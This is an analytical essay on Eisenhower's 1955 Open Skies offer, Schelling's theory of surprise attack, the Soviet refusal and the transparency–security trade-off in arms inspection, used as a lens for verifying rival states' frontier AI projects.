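# Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal and the 1992 Open Skies Treaty as models for AI transparency

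## Fear of surprise attack and the case for mutual observation

Open Skies refers to arrangements that let military rivals photograph each other's territory from the air. President Eisenhower proposed such an exchange to the Soviet Union at Geneva in 1955, but the Soviets refused. In 1992, NATO members and former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which came into force on 1 January 2002. It lets each party fly unarmed aircraft with inspected sensors over the others' territory after giving notice. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, but the remaining parties still conduct observation flights.

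*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should press their rivals to open AI projects to inspection, and likens this to the overflights under the Open Skies Treaty. Whether the comparison holds depends on what observing a rival accomplishes, and the best account of that predates both the treaty and modern AI.

### The burglar and the householder

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the defence think tank RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could end up fighting only because each fears what the other fears. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) starts with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the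 householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Each then has a reason to fire first, even if neither wants to kill the other.

This predicament arises only if striking first carries an advantage and both sides would still prefer no war to a successful surprise attack. If one side prefers war, the problem is ordinary aggression, and reassuring the aggressor will not solve it.

Schelling found that mutual suspicion in such a standoff does not turn a small chance of attack into a large one if both sides reason correctly, although that seems intuitive and he had tried to derive it. In his model, each side has a known chance of attacking even when attack makes no sense, for example through irrationality or by mistake. Each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and simultaneous attack at 0. If each side's chance of a senseless attack is 0.2, both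 still do best to wait, each knows this of the other, and their mutual suspicion adds no danger. If one side's chance exceeds 0.5, its opponent does better to attack, both can work that out, and both attack.

The gradual spiral reappears when the two sides cannot reliably tell whether they are under attack. In Schelling's model, each has a warning system that can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. More money and ingenuity reduce both errors, but with a given system a government can reduce one only by increasing the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will usually accept weaker evidence before launching what it believes to be retaliation, which makes it more likely to launch because of a seagull. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on the model's parameters, the danger settles at a higher level or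 keeps escalating, without either government choosing war.

Both sides would gain from an agreement to demand better evidence. Schelling saw that such an agreement would be almost impossible to enforce, because neither side can observe what standard of evidence the other will apply in a future crisis, and a breach might be discovered only when war began. He therefore looked for things that rivals could observe or change in advance. He suggested that the richer side might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, since an enemy less prone to false alarms is less dangerous. He also suggested letting the enemy observe, and he read the 1955 proposal as a way to convince the Soviet Union "through his own eyes" that the United States was not preparing an attack.

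### A worked example

Take two states, A and B, with invented payoffs. Each must wait or attack without knowing what the other will do.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10 each | A −10, B 7 |
| **A attacks** | A 7, B −10 | −5 each |

Both states like peace best. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to an attack by B. If A waits, its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*. If A attacks, its expected payoff is 7(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 7 − 12*p*. Waiting is at least as good as attacking when 10 − 20*p* ≥ 7 − 12*p*, or *p* ≤ 3/8.

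A footnote in Schelling's book gives the general rule. If A attacks a rival who would have waited, A gets 7 instead of 10, a loss of 3. If A waits and the rival attacks, A gets −10 instead of −5, a loss of 5. A should therefore wait as long as the odds of an attack are no worse than 3 to 5, a probability of 0.375. The rule also shows how a government can make itself less frightening. If surprise were worth only 4 to the attacker instead of 7, the loss from wrongly attacking would rise to 6 and the threshold to about 0.55. Schelling was enthusiastic about missile submarines, Soviet as well as American, for this reason, since an enemy has little to gain from a first strike against a force that can survive it.

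Suppose that A puts the chance of an attack by B at 0.45, slightly above the threshold. Waiting is then worth 1 to A and attacking is worth 1.6, so A attacks, even though B may have had no plan to do so.

Suppose instead that A can observe B before it decides. If B is preparing an attack, A's observers see the preparations with probability 0.7. If B is not, they mistakenly report preparations with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule is easier to follow with counts. Out of 1,000 cases in which A initially puts the probability that B is preparing an attack at 0.45, B is preparing one in 450, and the observers detect 315 of these and miss 135. Of the other 550 cases, the observers correctly report no preparations in 495 and raise a false alarm in 55.

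A therefore receives a clear report in 630 cases (63 per cent), and B is preparing an attack in 135 of them. After a clear report, A's belief that B is preparing an attack falls to 135/630, or about 0.21, and A waits. In the other 370 cases, the same observers and equipment produce an alarming report. B is preparing an attack in 315 of these, so A's belief rises to about 0.85 and A attacks with more conviction than before.

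Observation can harm an innocent B when A starts out calmer, though it looks like a clear improvement here because A was going to attack anyway. If A's initial belief is 0.2, it would wait if it didn't observe B. An alarming report raises that belief to about 0.64, well over the threshold, and in 80 cases out of 1,000 A attacks an innocent B only because A's observers made a mistake. A still does better on average, since it also catches some real attacks. But an innocent B is worse off than if nobody had looked, so it has good reason to care how the observing is done and who interprets the pictures.

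When A's belief starts at 0.45, even fairly poor observers can reassure it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, they need to catch only 34 per cent of real preparations for a clear report to lower A's belief to 0.375. Catching more real preparations makes a clear report more reassuring, but only a lower false-alarm rate helps an innocent state that would otherwise set off an alarm.

The example holds B's conduct fixed, whereas in Schelling's problem B is making the same calculation about A. The argument for making observation mutual is that if B can observe A as well, and knows that A has seen nothing alarming, B has less reason to fear a pre-emptive attack and so less reason to launch one. On the other hand, the example gives A only two moves, whereas a real government that receives an alarming report can raise its alert, get its bombers into the air or demand an explanation. Schelling thought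 such steps valuable but short-lived, because fuel runs out and pilots tire. He concluded that a government had to work out beforehand what it would demand of the other side during the few days that a high alert might provide.

### Confidence-building and verification

Governments observe one another to build confidence and to verify compliance. A confidence-building measure shows intentions or activities without limiting anyone's forces, while verification checks that a party keeps to a stated limit or declaration. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty sets no ceiling on tanks or missiles, so its observation flights are confidence-building measures in their own right. The crew photographs what is there, and the observing party draws its own conclusions.

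Nuclear arms control has the fullest record of verification, which Baker (2023) reviews in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under the nonproliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors measure it, study the layout of the facilities and keep them under surveillance. Verification depends on comparing what a state has declared with what the inspectors find, which can mislead if they look only where the state has invited them. Baker notes that an early version of the system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

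Schelling drew a related distinction between how well an inspection scheme uncovers the truth when the other side is hiding it and how well it lets a government prove the truth when it wants to be believed. He compared this to the difference between a procedure for discovering the guilty and one that lets the innocent establish their innocence. In the worked example, an inspector looking for violations tries to raise the 0.7, while a guilty rival tries to lower it. An innocent state that wants to reassure others tries to change the 0.1, and it can help the observers by parking its aircraft in the open or explaining a movement before anyone asks.

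The two tasks also allow different amounts of time. Long-term inspection relies mostly on the absence of evidence, since inspectors who have searched for years and found nothing have some reason to believe that nothing is there. In a crisis, a government may have only hours and needs positive evidence of where the other side's forces are. Schelling therefore argued that states should build more inspection capacity than a peacetime agreement needs, so that inspectors with working radios are already in place when both sides badly want to show that they are not attacking.

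Confidence-building also has a political advantage. In his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling pointed out that a country can adopt measures against surprise attack without renouncing its military policy. A general can support them as a way to improve his own side's position, which is harder to do with disarmament.

Baker argues that weak verification can encourage cheating, because parties who doubt the inspectors fear detection less and have more reason to cheat early, before the others do. This assumes that each party would cheat if it expected the others to. Where that holds, the reciprocal fear persists within the agreement as a fear that others will cheat first. Stronger observation could reduce that fear, but it runs into the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors who see enough to reassure the parties may also see what an attacker would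 like to know.

### The same fear about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems by running an enormous quantity of calculations to adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the system performs well. Compute means both these calculations and the chips that perform them. Frontier training takes thousands of highly specialised chips, housed in AI data centres, which are large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the leading companies spend far more on compute than on researchers or data, and most of the world's AI compute sits in large data centres. A rival can therefore find the buildings fairly easily. The weights are a file, so a thief can obtain the model by copying them without removing the original.

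The AI counterpart of a surprise attack is a sudden breakthrough. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the worry that AI systems might speed up AI research, each generation helping to build a better one, and give one country a decisive advantage before others could respond. Some analysts fear that such a country could neutralise its rival's nuclear deterrent by locating the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

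A state with this fear can pre-empt its rival by racing to finish first, spending less time on safety, or by sabotaging the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating acts of sabotage, from spying and quiet tampering with a training run, through open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, up to missile strikes on the building. They think the prospect of sabotage could keep the peace much as the prospect of nuclear retaliation has, because no government would seek dominance if its rivals were sure to wreck the attempt.

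Rendall and colleagues doubt whether states would go as far as preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the researchers think the danger would be much greater if it became clear that the other side's AI was improving itself at runaway speed. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. This matters for any inspection scheme because inspectors could be the ones who reveal the runaway improvement. Their finding would be the alarming report in the worked example, and it would be alarming even if it were true and the observed state meant no harm.

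The analogy with missiles fails on retaliation. A nuclear power that waits can still expect to survive if its own forces could answer an attack, and the more destructive the war would be, the more a rival would need to gain before it struck. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to human-level AI as a game with no credible second strike of this kind. In the model, a state that holds back does not reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision. This result depends on the rival pressing ahead whatever the waiting state does. If the rival is hurrying because it believes that everyone else is, seeing another state hold back might persuade it to slow down.

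The threat of sabotage can partly replace the deterrence that missile submarines provide, but sabotage has to happen before a rival's AI project succeeds, while a submarine can retaliate after an attack. A government that relies on sabotage must therefore know how far the project has progressed. If it does not know, it has a reason to act early.

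## Eisenhower's offer at Geneva, 1954–1955

### What Washington feared and could not see

In 1954 the American government thought a war with the Soviet Union might begin with a surprise bomber attack, but it did not know how many bombers the Soviets had. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led the main study of the danger. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Killian* (1986), he recalled that inaccurate intelligence about a large Soviet bomber fleet had caused much of the alarm. The alarm led the government to build the DEW Line, a chain of Arctic radar stations that would report any aircraft crossing it. Killian said Eisenhower's own worry about surprise attack came from his military experience and from Pearl Harbor.

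Killian's panel drew on more than forty scientists and reported on 14 February 1955. It wanted top priority for long-range missiles and for missiles at sea, which became the submarine force that Schelling later valued. A smaller group under Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, looked for better ways to gather intelligence. The group became convinced that the U-2, an aircraft Lockheed was secretly developing, could photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet, higher than Soviet defences could then reach. Eisenhower approved its construction in late 1954, so he was already preparing to photograph the Soviet Union when he offered to do it by agreement.

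American intelligence agencies formed a task force on the 1955 proposal shortly after Geneva. Its papers survive in a file titled *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (CIA, 1955), after an unrelated memo at the front. The task force's first list of things to watch included bomber bases, aircraft factories, nuclear weapons stores, missile launch sites, submarine bases and stocks of biological and chemical weapons. The task force then asked whether the United States knew enough about the Soviet Union to write a complete list of danger points, or would need a long period of trial and error before it could rely on inspection.

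### From Quantico to Eisenhower's villa

On 10 May 1955 the United States, Britain and France invited the Soviet Union to a summit in Geneva. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, gathered experts at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, to work out what the United States might propose at the summit. The State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco on Procedures* records that the economist W. W. Rostow chaired the group.

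According to *Open Skies* (Boulden 1990), a history of the proposal that draws on Rostow's account, the panel believed that the United States was ahead in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead within five years. It therefore wanted a proposal that would test whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament. If they were not, the United States could start a large programme of military spending to stay ahead. The panel thought that Soviet willingness to accept intrusive inspection would be a good test, because no arms agreement would be worth much without inspection.

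Max Millikan of MIT suggested mutual inspection from the air, an idea he had heard at an arms control session in Cambridge. The panel's report of 10 June recommended two agreements. Under the first, the two sides would inspect each other's military installations and weapons but would limit none of them until they had learned whether inspection worked. The second was a convention giving aircraft of any nationality the right to fly over any country for peaceful purposes, with control points to inspect and register them. This was much broader than anything Eisenhower later offered.

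Accounts differ about who deserves the credit. Rostow's 1982 book traces the idea to Quantico, according to the description in Ample Reads' *Open Skies*. A photograph caption in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *President Eisenhower and Harold Stassen* describes Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, as largely responsible for drafting the proposal. The editorial notes to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* also trace the idea to Quantico, but they place Stassen in the group that discussed it in Paris and recommended it to Eisenhower by telegram on 19 July. He could well have helped to draft a proposal that others had thought of.

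The panel had critics inside the government. Two weeks after the panel reported, a memo by Lieutenant Colonel Corso (1955), *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, called many of its proposals unrealistic. Corso objected to the premise that arms control requires trust, because he thought nobody could trust Communists. None of his ten points deals with aerial inspection, which is arguably most useful between governments that do not trust each other. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared the United States might propose something for the sake of the moment and regret it later.

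Eisenhower's advisers settled the matter at his villa in Geneva on the evening of 20 July. The State Department's *July 20, 1955* quotes an account of the meeting by Livingston Merchant, a senior official in the department. Nobody argued against the proposal. The most serious debate was about whether Eisenhower should make it part of a general speech on disarmament or the whole speech. Boulden reports that Dulles came to support the idea because it had "drama and substance" and carried no risk for the United States. Those present agreed to keep it secret from the British, the French and the rest of the American delegation, but to hint that something was coming.

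### What Eisenhower offered

Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, began by saying that the United States knew of no way to be certain that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, or to learn its true military spending. The Americans had already conceded part of this in March, when they pointed out how hard it was to account for all past production of nuclear materials, according to a chronology from the Eisenhower Library hosted online by ICAAD, an advocacy group. Eisenhower concluded that many earlier disarmament plans promised more than inspectors could check. He proposed to start with inspection, find out how well it worked, and then reduce armaments only as far as inspectors could confirm the reductions.

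Eisenhower then proposed to the Soviet delegates that each country give the other a "complete blueprint" of its military establishments across the country. Each would also provide the other with "ample facilities" for aerial reconnaissance, where visitors could take any pictures they chose and bring them home to study. He wanted the exchange to start immediately and described it as only a beginning.

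The blueprints and the photographs would have made each other more useful. Observers could have used the blueprints to decide where to point their cameras, which matters a great deal if the task force could not list the danger points itself. Because they could also have photographed places the blueprints left out, hiding a base would have carried some risk of discovery. The early nuclear inspectors lacked this second advantage because they concentrated on declared sites.

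A thunderstorm put out the lights as Eisenhower finished, and he told the room he hadn't known his words would do that. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, welcomed the offer and suggested trying joint inspection in a zone on both sides of the line dividing Europe. Edgar Faure, the French premier, wanted governments to publish their force levels and military programmes, with inspectors to check the figures.

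Eisenhower made the offer in only a few sentences and left most of the terms open. He did not say how many flights each side could make, how low they could go, what cameras they could carry or whose aircraft they would use. He spoke of photography "within our countries", which did not cover American bases abroad, Soviet forces in Eastern Europe or the territory of any ally. Some of this vagueness suited the conference, which the Western governments had agreed would look for "approaches" and would not try to settle matters of substance. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting With the President* (1955) records that Dulles had reminded Eisenhower of this on 16 July.

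The gaps caused trouble at home within a week. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), the minutes for 28 July, records that Stassen wanted to make clear that "blueprint" did not include nuclear weapon designs. Eisenhower replied that of course it did not. Senator William Knowland had imagined hundreds of Soviet aircraft over the United States, all dropping nuclear bombs at once during a "peaceful" reconnaissance mission. Dulles answered that the number of aircraft might be quite small, though the speech ruled out neither possibility.

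In its terms of reference of 18 August, the task force in the CIA file noted that Eisenhower seemed to have limited the observers to photography, but suspected that he had not meant to. It decided to consider electronic sensors and ground observers as well. It thought inspection might have to extend beyond the two countries, since an attack could start from a Soviet ally or target an American one. The task force still had to work out minimum acceptable standards for altitude, equipment and freedom of movement, how often to photograph the most important targets, and how the Soviets might conceal things. It also asked how quickly analysts could process the photographs and report their findings, because pictures of bombers preparing to leave would give no warning if nobody examined them until after the raid.

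### The outline plan of 30 August

On 30 August the United States gave the United Nations disarmament subcommittee an outline of how the exchange would work. Boulden describes its main terms, which filled some gaps in the speech.

| | Speech, 21 July | Outline plan, 30 August |
|---|---|---|
| **Blueprints** | "Complete", but with no list of contents | Identity, strength, command structure and location of all major forces, including organised reserves and paramilitaries; a full list of military plants and installations |
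| **Timing** | Immediate start | Exchange in stages, with each side handing over similar information at the same time |
| **Checks on the ground** | None specified | Immediate spot checks; observers with the armed forces and at key points |
| **Number of flights** | Not stated | Unlimited |
| **Aircraft and crew** | Not stated | The visitor's own aircraft and equipment, with a host representative on every flight |
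| **Territory** | The United States and the Soviet Union | The United States and the Soviet Union |

Because the exchange would go in stages, neither country would have to reveal everything before seeing whether the other was complying. The host representative and the agreed entry and exit points would probably also have eased Knowland's fear, since a country would know which foreign aircraft were overhead and have someone aboard each one. The United States left the choice of those points, the clearance of crews and the control of air traffic to later negotiation.

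The ground observers were a concession to Moscow. On 10 May the Soviets had proposed control posts at places such as ports and railway junctions, to give warning if an army began to mass. Eisenhower thought their plan needed too many inspectors to be practical, but at Geneva he told Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, that he would accept it if the Soviets accepted his. On 28 July he told the National Security Council to keep pressing the American proposal, even if that meant accepting some of the Soviet one.

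The plan still did not cover bases abroad, and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, complained about this in September. The United States had also offered unlimited flights before establishing how many it would need or how much protection against surprise attack they would provide. The intelligence task force had written down its basic questions only twelve days before the offer. Stassen had appointed eight further task forces to design the inspection system in detail, and their work was not due until 15 October.

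### Why Eisenhower made the offer

Eisenhower may have meant the offer sincerely, as a first step towards disarmament, or as propaganda, expecting a refusal. Some have suspected that it was cover for the spy flights he was already preparing.

The case that Eisenhower was sincere rests largely on what he and his advisers said in private. The diplomat Charles Bohlen took notes as the leaders talked over a buffet after the speech. His *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records Eisenhower telling Marshal Georgy Zhukov, his wartime counterpart, that Zhukov would have given a great many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true of wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides that neither was about to attack. The next day, Khrushchev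 remarked that people at conferences often made proposals they knew the other side would reject. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal."

At the meeting of 28 July, Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the plan as if it were a propaganda stunt. He wanted to send the Soviets a detailed note and to avoid criticising them for at least a month. The minutes were top secret, so his remarks were not meant for the public. Still, a government that wanted a propaganda victory would also try to hide that aim, and at the same meeting Dulles described putting the Soviet Union on the defensive at Geneva as a success.

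The task force's papers are stronger evidence that the offer was more than a stunt. Its members started from the assumption that Moscow would accept and considered what might go wrong if the scheme worked. They noted that if people came to believe that nuclear war was no longer possible, Communist governments might feel freer to fight small local wars. Officials would have had little reason to ask such questions in secret if they had all regarded the offer as a stunt. However, the papers show less about Eisenhower than about the people working for him, who may simply have been preparing for an unlikely event.

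The most direct evidence for the propaganda reading is a remark attributed to Eisenhower. *President Eisenhower presents his “Open Skies” plan* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) reports that he was later quoted as saying he had known the Soviets would never accept, and had thought a refusal would make them look like the main obstacle to arms control. It does not give the date or occasion of the remark. The remark fits the reasoning of the Quantico panel, for whom a refusal would have been useful, and the secrecy that kept the speech a surprise. The publicity afterwards also supports this reading. In December the government was promoting the scheme with an exhibition in New York. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, later criticized the publicity, saying that few ideas had ever received such a worldwide build-up and that the United States had given the Soviets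 a bargaining asset by committing itself so publicly.

Eisenhower's 1963 memoir, *Mandate for Change*, gives a different account. In the passages Boulden quotes, he recalls that Bulganin saw real merit in the proposal, that Soviet resistance to inspection seemed for a time to be weakening, and that he spent the rest of the conference trying to win Khrushchev over. He may have embellished the story. The delegation's telegram, admittedly a summary, reports only that Bulganin said the leaders had made frank statements that would no doubt be important. Both recollections could also be true if Eisenhower arrived expecting a refusal and briefly became hopeful when Bulganin did not refuse at once.

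The suspicion that the offer was cover for the U-2 comes from the timing and the people involved. On 17 March 1955, just before Killian's panel briefed the National Security Council, Eisenhower held a smaller session in his office on intelligence and covert activities. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 241st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) does not mention the U-2, but it lists Killian and Land as present. Rockefeller also attended, as did Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Anderson; and Colonel Andrew Goodpaster of the White House staff. These four were all in Eisenhower's villa on 20 July, so several of the people who settled on the offer probably knew about the aircraft.

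This does not make the offer a cover story. A secret flight needs no public explanation unless someone discovers it, and if the Soviets had accepted, the United States could have taken its photographs legally and at much less risk. Eisenhower had also not yet approved flying the U-2 over the Soviet Union, only building it. According to HISTORY.com, he approved the flights a few months after the Soviets refused. The refusal may well have made that decision easier, but the minutes of July 1955 do not connect the two programmes.

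Boulden concludes that the proposal was meant to test Soviet seriousness and, if it succeeded, to reduce the secrecy around the Soviet armed forces. This interpretation seems to fit the evidence best. Eisenhower probably did not expect Moscow to accept, but he had good reason to keep his word if it did, because the United States would have learned far more from the exchange than from its existing sources. That advantage also made the offer hard for the Soviets to trust, because US intelligence agencies would have the photographs even if Eisenhower was sincere.

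## The Soviet refusal and the partial schemes that followed, 1955–1960

Khrushchev turned the offer down within hours. Bulganin, who was chairing the session, had promised to study it, but at the buffet afterwards Khrushchev told Eisenhower that he disagreed with his premier. Bohlen described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative", though Khrushchev was polite about it. In the *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* (1955), Dulles reported that Zhukov and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had also been very negative.

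Bulganin gave the formal Soviet answer two months after the proposal, setting out his objections in a letter of 19 September 1955. Eisenhower replied on 11 October that a full response would have to wait until his doctors let him do more, but that he found Bulganin's attention to the plan encouraging (Eisenhower, 1955, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*). Bulganin declined again on 1 February 1956.

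### Moscow's objections

Khrushchev's main charge was espionage. He told Eisenhower that the flights would help neither disarmament nor security, and would merely let the two intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. In Eisenhower's memoir, which Boulden quotes, Khrushchev calls the idea a "bald espionage plot". The pictures would indeed have gone to intelligence services. They could have calmed a nervous government by confirming that an airfield was quiet, but they would also have revealed its exact location.

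The Soviets also complained that the plan reduced no weapons. In October 1955 Molotov showed some willingness to accept aerial photography, but only in the final stage of an agreement to cut armaments and eliminate nuclear weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate at the disarmament talks, objected in 1956 that the Americans had separated control from any practical disarmament. The Americans would not cut forces until they knew that inspection worked, but the Soviets would not allow aerial photography until the cuts were nearly complete, when there would have been much less to photograph.

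In his letter, Bulganin objected mainly that the plan left out forces in other countries, especially those at the American bases around the Soviet Union. He had no objection in principle to exchanging military information, provided that all states submitted theirs to an international body. His complaint about forces abroad was reasonable, but it can't have been decisive, because Moscow still refused after the United States offered on 7 October to extend the inspection to other countries, including its overseas bases.

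The Soviet fear that photographs would supply a list of bombing targets is better documented in American papers than in Soviet ones. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite a top secret paper prepared for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963. Its analysts thought the main Soviet worry about inspection was that access to Soviet territory would help the United States find targets for a strike on Soviet weapons. The Soviets had come close to saying so themselves in 1959, when they told the UN General Assembly that, until disarmament was complete, a rival might use what inspectors learned against the inspected country.

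Moscow may also have refused because secrecy hid its weakness, a motive it could hardly announce. American photographs would have corrected Washington's exaggerated idea of the Soviet bomber fleet. Khrushchev later claimed to have numerous intercontinental missiles, which only a closed country could do without fear of contradiction. In a well-documented parallel, Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A British minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman found no comparable Soviet document, and they note that internal Soviet discussions are hard to obtain. The motive is therefore a plausible inference. Exposing Soviet weakness would have calmed American fears of a surprise attack, but it would also have shown American leaders that they could threaten the Soviet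 Union more safely.

Bulganin gave the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, a different argument on 5 August. He said aerial photography could not work because both countries were so large that they could hide anything they wanted. This is hard to reconcile with the espionage charge, since photographs that missed whatever a country wanted to hide would be of little use for spying.

### When observation can support a deal

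Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests how both Soviet arguments could be right. They argue that the transparency–security trade-off explains why arms control agreements are rare, even though arms races are expensive and a state can let its rival look to prove it is keeping an agreement.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other tries to find out. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and other intelligence it gathers alone, or it can accept monitoring. Monitoring makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also help the rival in a war or an arms race, because inspectors who come to look for one thing learn about others.

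An agreement with inspection has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which is the security requirement. The first sets a minimum level of observation and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off without the arms race.

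An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that if the United States and the Soviet Union avoid an arms race, everything they are bargaining over is worth 10, counting all future years. In a race the United States would get 5 and the Soviet Union 3, and the remaining 2 would be wasted. If the Soviets secretly built a powerful new weapon, they would get 8. Each year of trying to build it would reduce their payoff by 0.1 and have a one-in-five chance of success. Both governments value next year's payoffs at 90 per cent of this year's.

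A secret attempt gains the Soviets 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.8 compared with ending up in a race. To discourage it, the United States can offer them a reward of at most 2, the amount a race would waste. They lose that reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon would then be obvious, or if it fails and the Americans detect it. If *t* is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*) × 2. For this loss to at least equal the gain, American monitoring must detect at least about 31% of failed attempts (*t* ≈ 0.31).

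The Soviets could also expel the inspectors and arm openly. That would be worth about 3.9 to them (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3, less a small deduction for the attempt itself). An agreement would have to give them at least that much, which leaves at most 6.1 for the United States. If the inspectors' photographs raised the value of an arms race to the United States from 5 to more than 6.1, the United States would do better to use the photographs in a race than to keep the agreement.

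Suppose American intelligence can detect 10 per cent of failed attempts without Soviet help. If each further ten percentage points of detection improved American prospects in a race by 0.1, inspectors who caught half of the failed attempts would satisfy both governments. If each ten points improved them by 0.6, American prospects would pass 6.1 before detection reached 29 per cent, so the Soviets could not safely allow the 31 per cent that the Americans need, and there would be no agreement.

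The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look for and what other secrets are nearby. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspection, because the ships took years to build and spies could see them in the dockyards. Inspection also became easier to accept when negotiators changed its design. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, the Americans first demanded access to almost any missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept such access themselves. They later proposed inspecting a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

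### Does the trade-off explain the refusal?

The model deals with agreements to limit arms, so it fits the 1955 proposal awkwardly. Under such an agreement, a state that accepts inspection benefits because its rival stops arming or makes concessions. Eisenhower offered no limits. The Soviets would have gained a less nervous opponent and photographs of a country that was already fairly open, while the Americans would have gained a view of a mostly closed one. With so little to gain, the Soviets had reason to refuse even a moderate military risk. Their complaint that the plan reduced no weapons therefore looks more substantial.

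The rest of the model fits rather well. Washington would have needed a great deal of observation to feel safe, because bombers can leave quickly and the Soviet Union was enormous. Someone planning a bombing raid would have needed much less, because one good photograph could show the position of an airfield for years. The photographs could therefore have been too patchy to prove that no attack was coming, as Bulganin argued, and still have helped an American attacker, as Khrushchev's charge of espionage implied.

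American officials had noticed the same problem on their own side. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA wrote that freer inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but would increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The agency concluded that the United States would gain more general information than the Soviets, but that the Soviets would "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research.

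Ideology, the main rival explanation for the Soviet refusal, cannot by itself explain why the Soviet Union accepted some kinds of inspection and refused others. On this explanation, a closed Communist state rejected foreign inspectors on principle. The State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* leans toward this view when it describes an established Soviet policy of refusing international inspection "in any form". That description is too sweeping, because the Soviets themselves proposed foreign observers at ground control posts in 1955. They accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica in 1959, where it threatened none of their military secrets, and in the 1960s they proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them. By 1987, still under Communist rule, they had accepted inspectors at home.

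Ideology may still have contributed. The American analysts of 1963 thought Soviet leaders had a secondary but "fundamental objection" to any authority on their territory that they did not control. Coe and Vaynman's theory can explain this objection because it covers threats to a regime as well as threats to a country, but this also makes the theory harder to refute. They also report that Soviet political leaders in the 1980s came to believe their generals had resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Some of the earlier resistance may have had the same cause, in which case it protected officials more than it protected the country.

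Khrushchev also suspected that the offer was not serious. Eisenhower told the National Security Council on 28 July that Khrushchev had called it impractical and primarily a propaganda move, according to the minutes published by the State Department. The suspicion had some basis, since Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. But if the Soviet government had seen no danger in the flights, it could have tested the offer by accepting. The trade-off best explains why it did not, although much of the evidence for this explanation is American guesses about Soviet motives.

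Publicity was unlikely to change this. In December 1955 the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to urge priority for Eisenhower's plan and the Soviet ground posts, and later that month Khrushchev attacked the plan in a speech. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the American campaign as an attempt to put the greatest possible moral pressure on Moscow, and noted that such pressure had eventually persuaded the Soviets to accept Eisenhower's plan for an international pool of atomic materials. Pressure could make refusing Open Skies embarrassing, but the photographs would still be just as useful to a bomber crew.

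### Ground posts and inspection zones

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of when rival great powers can manage nuclear dangers together, uses the 1955 proposal as its example of failure. The American and Soviet governments still kept returning to smaller versions of the idea, which might have reduced the military risk enough to make some observation acceptable.

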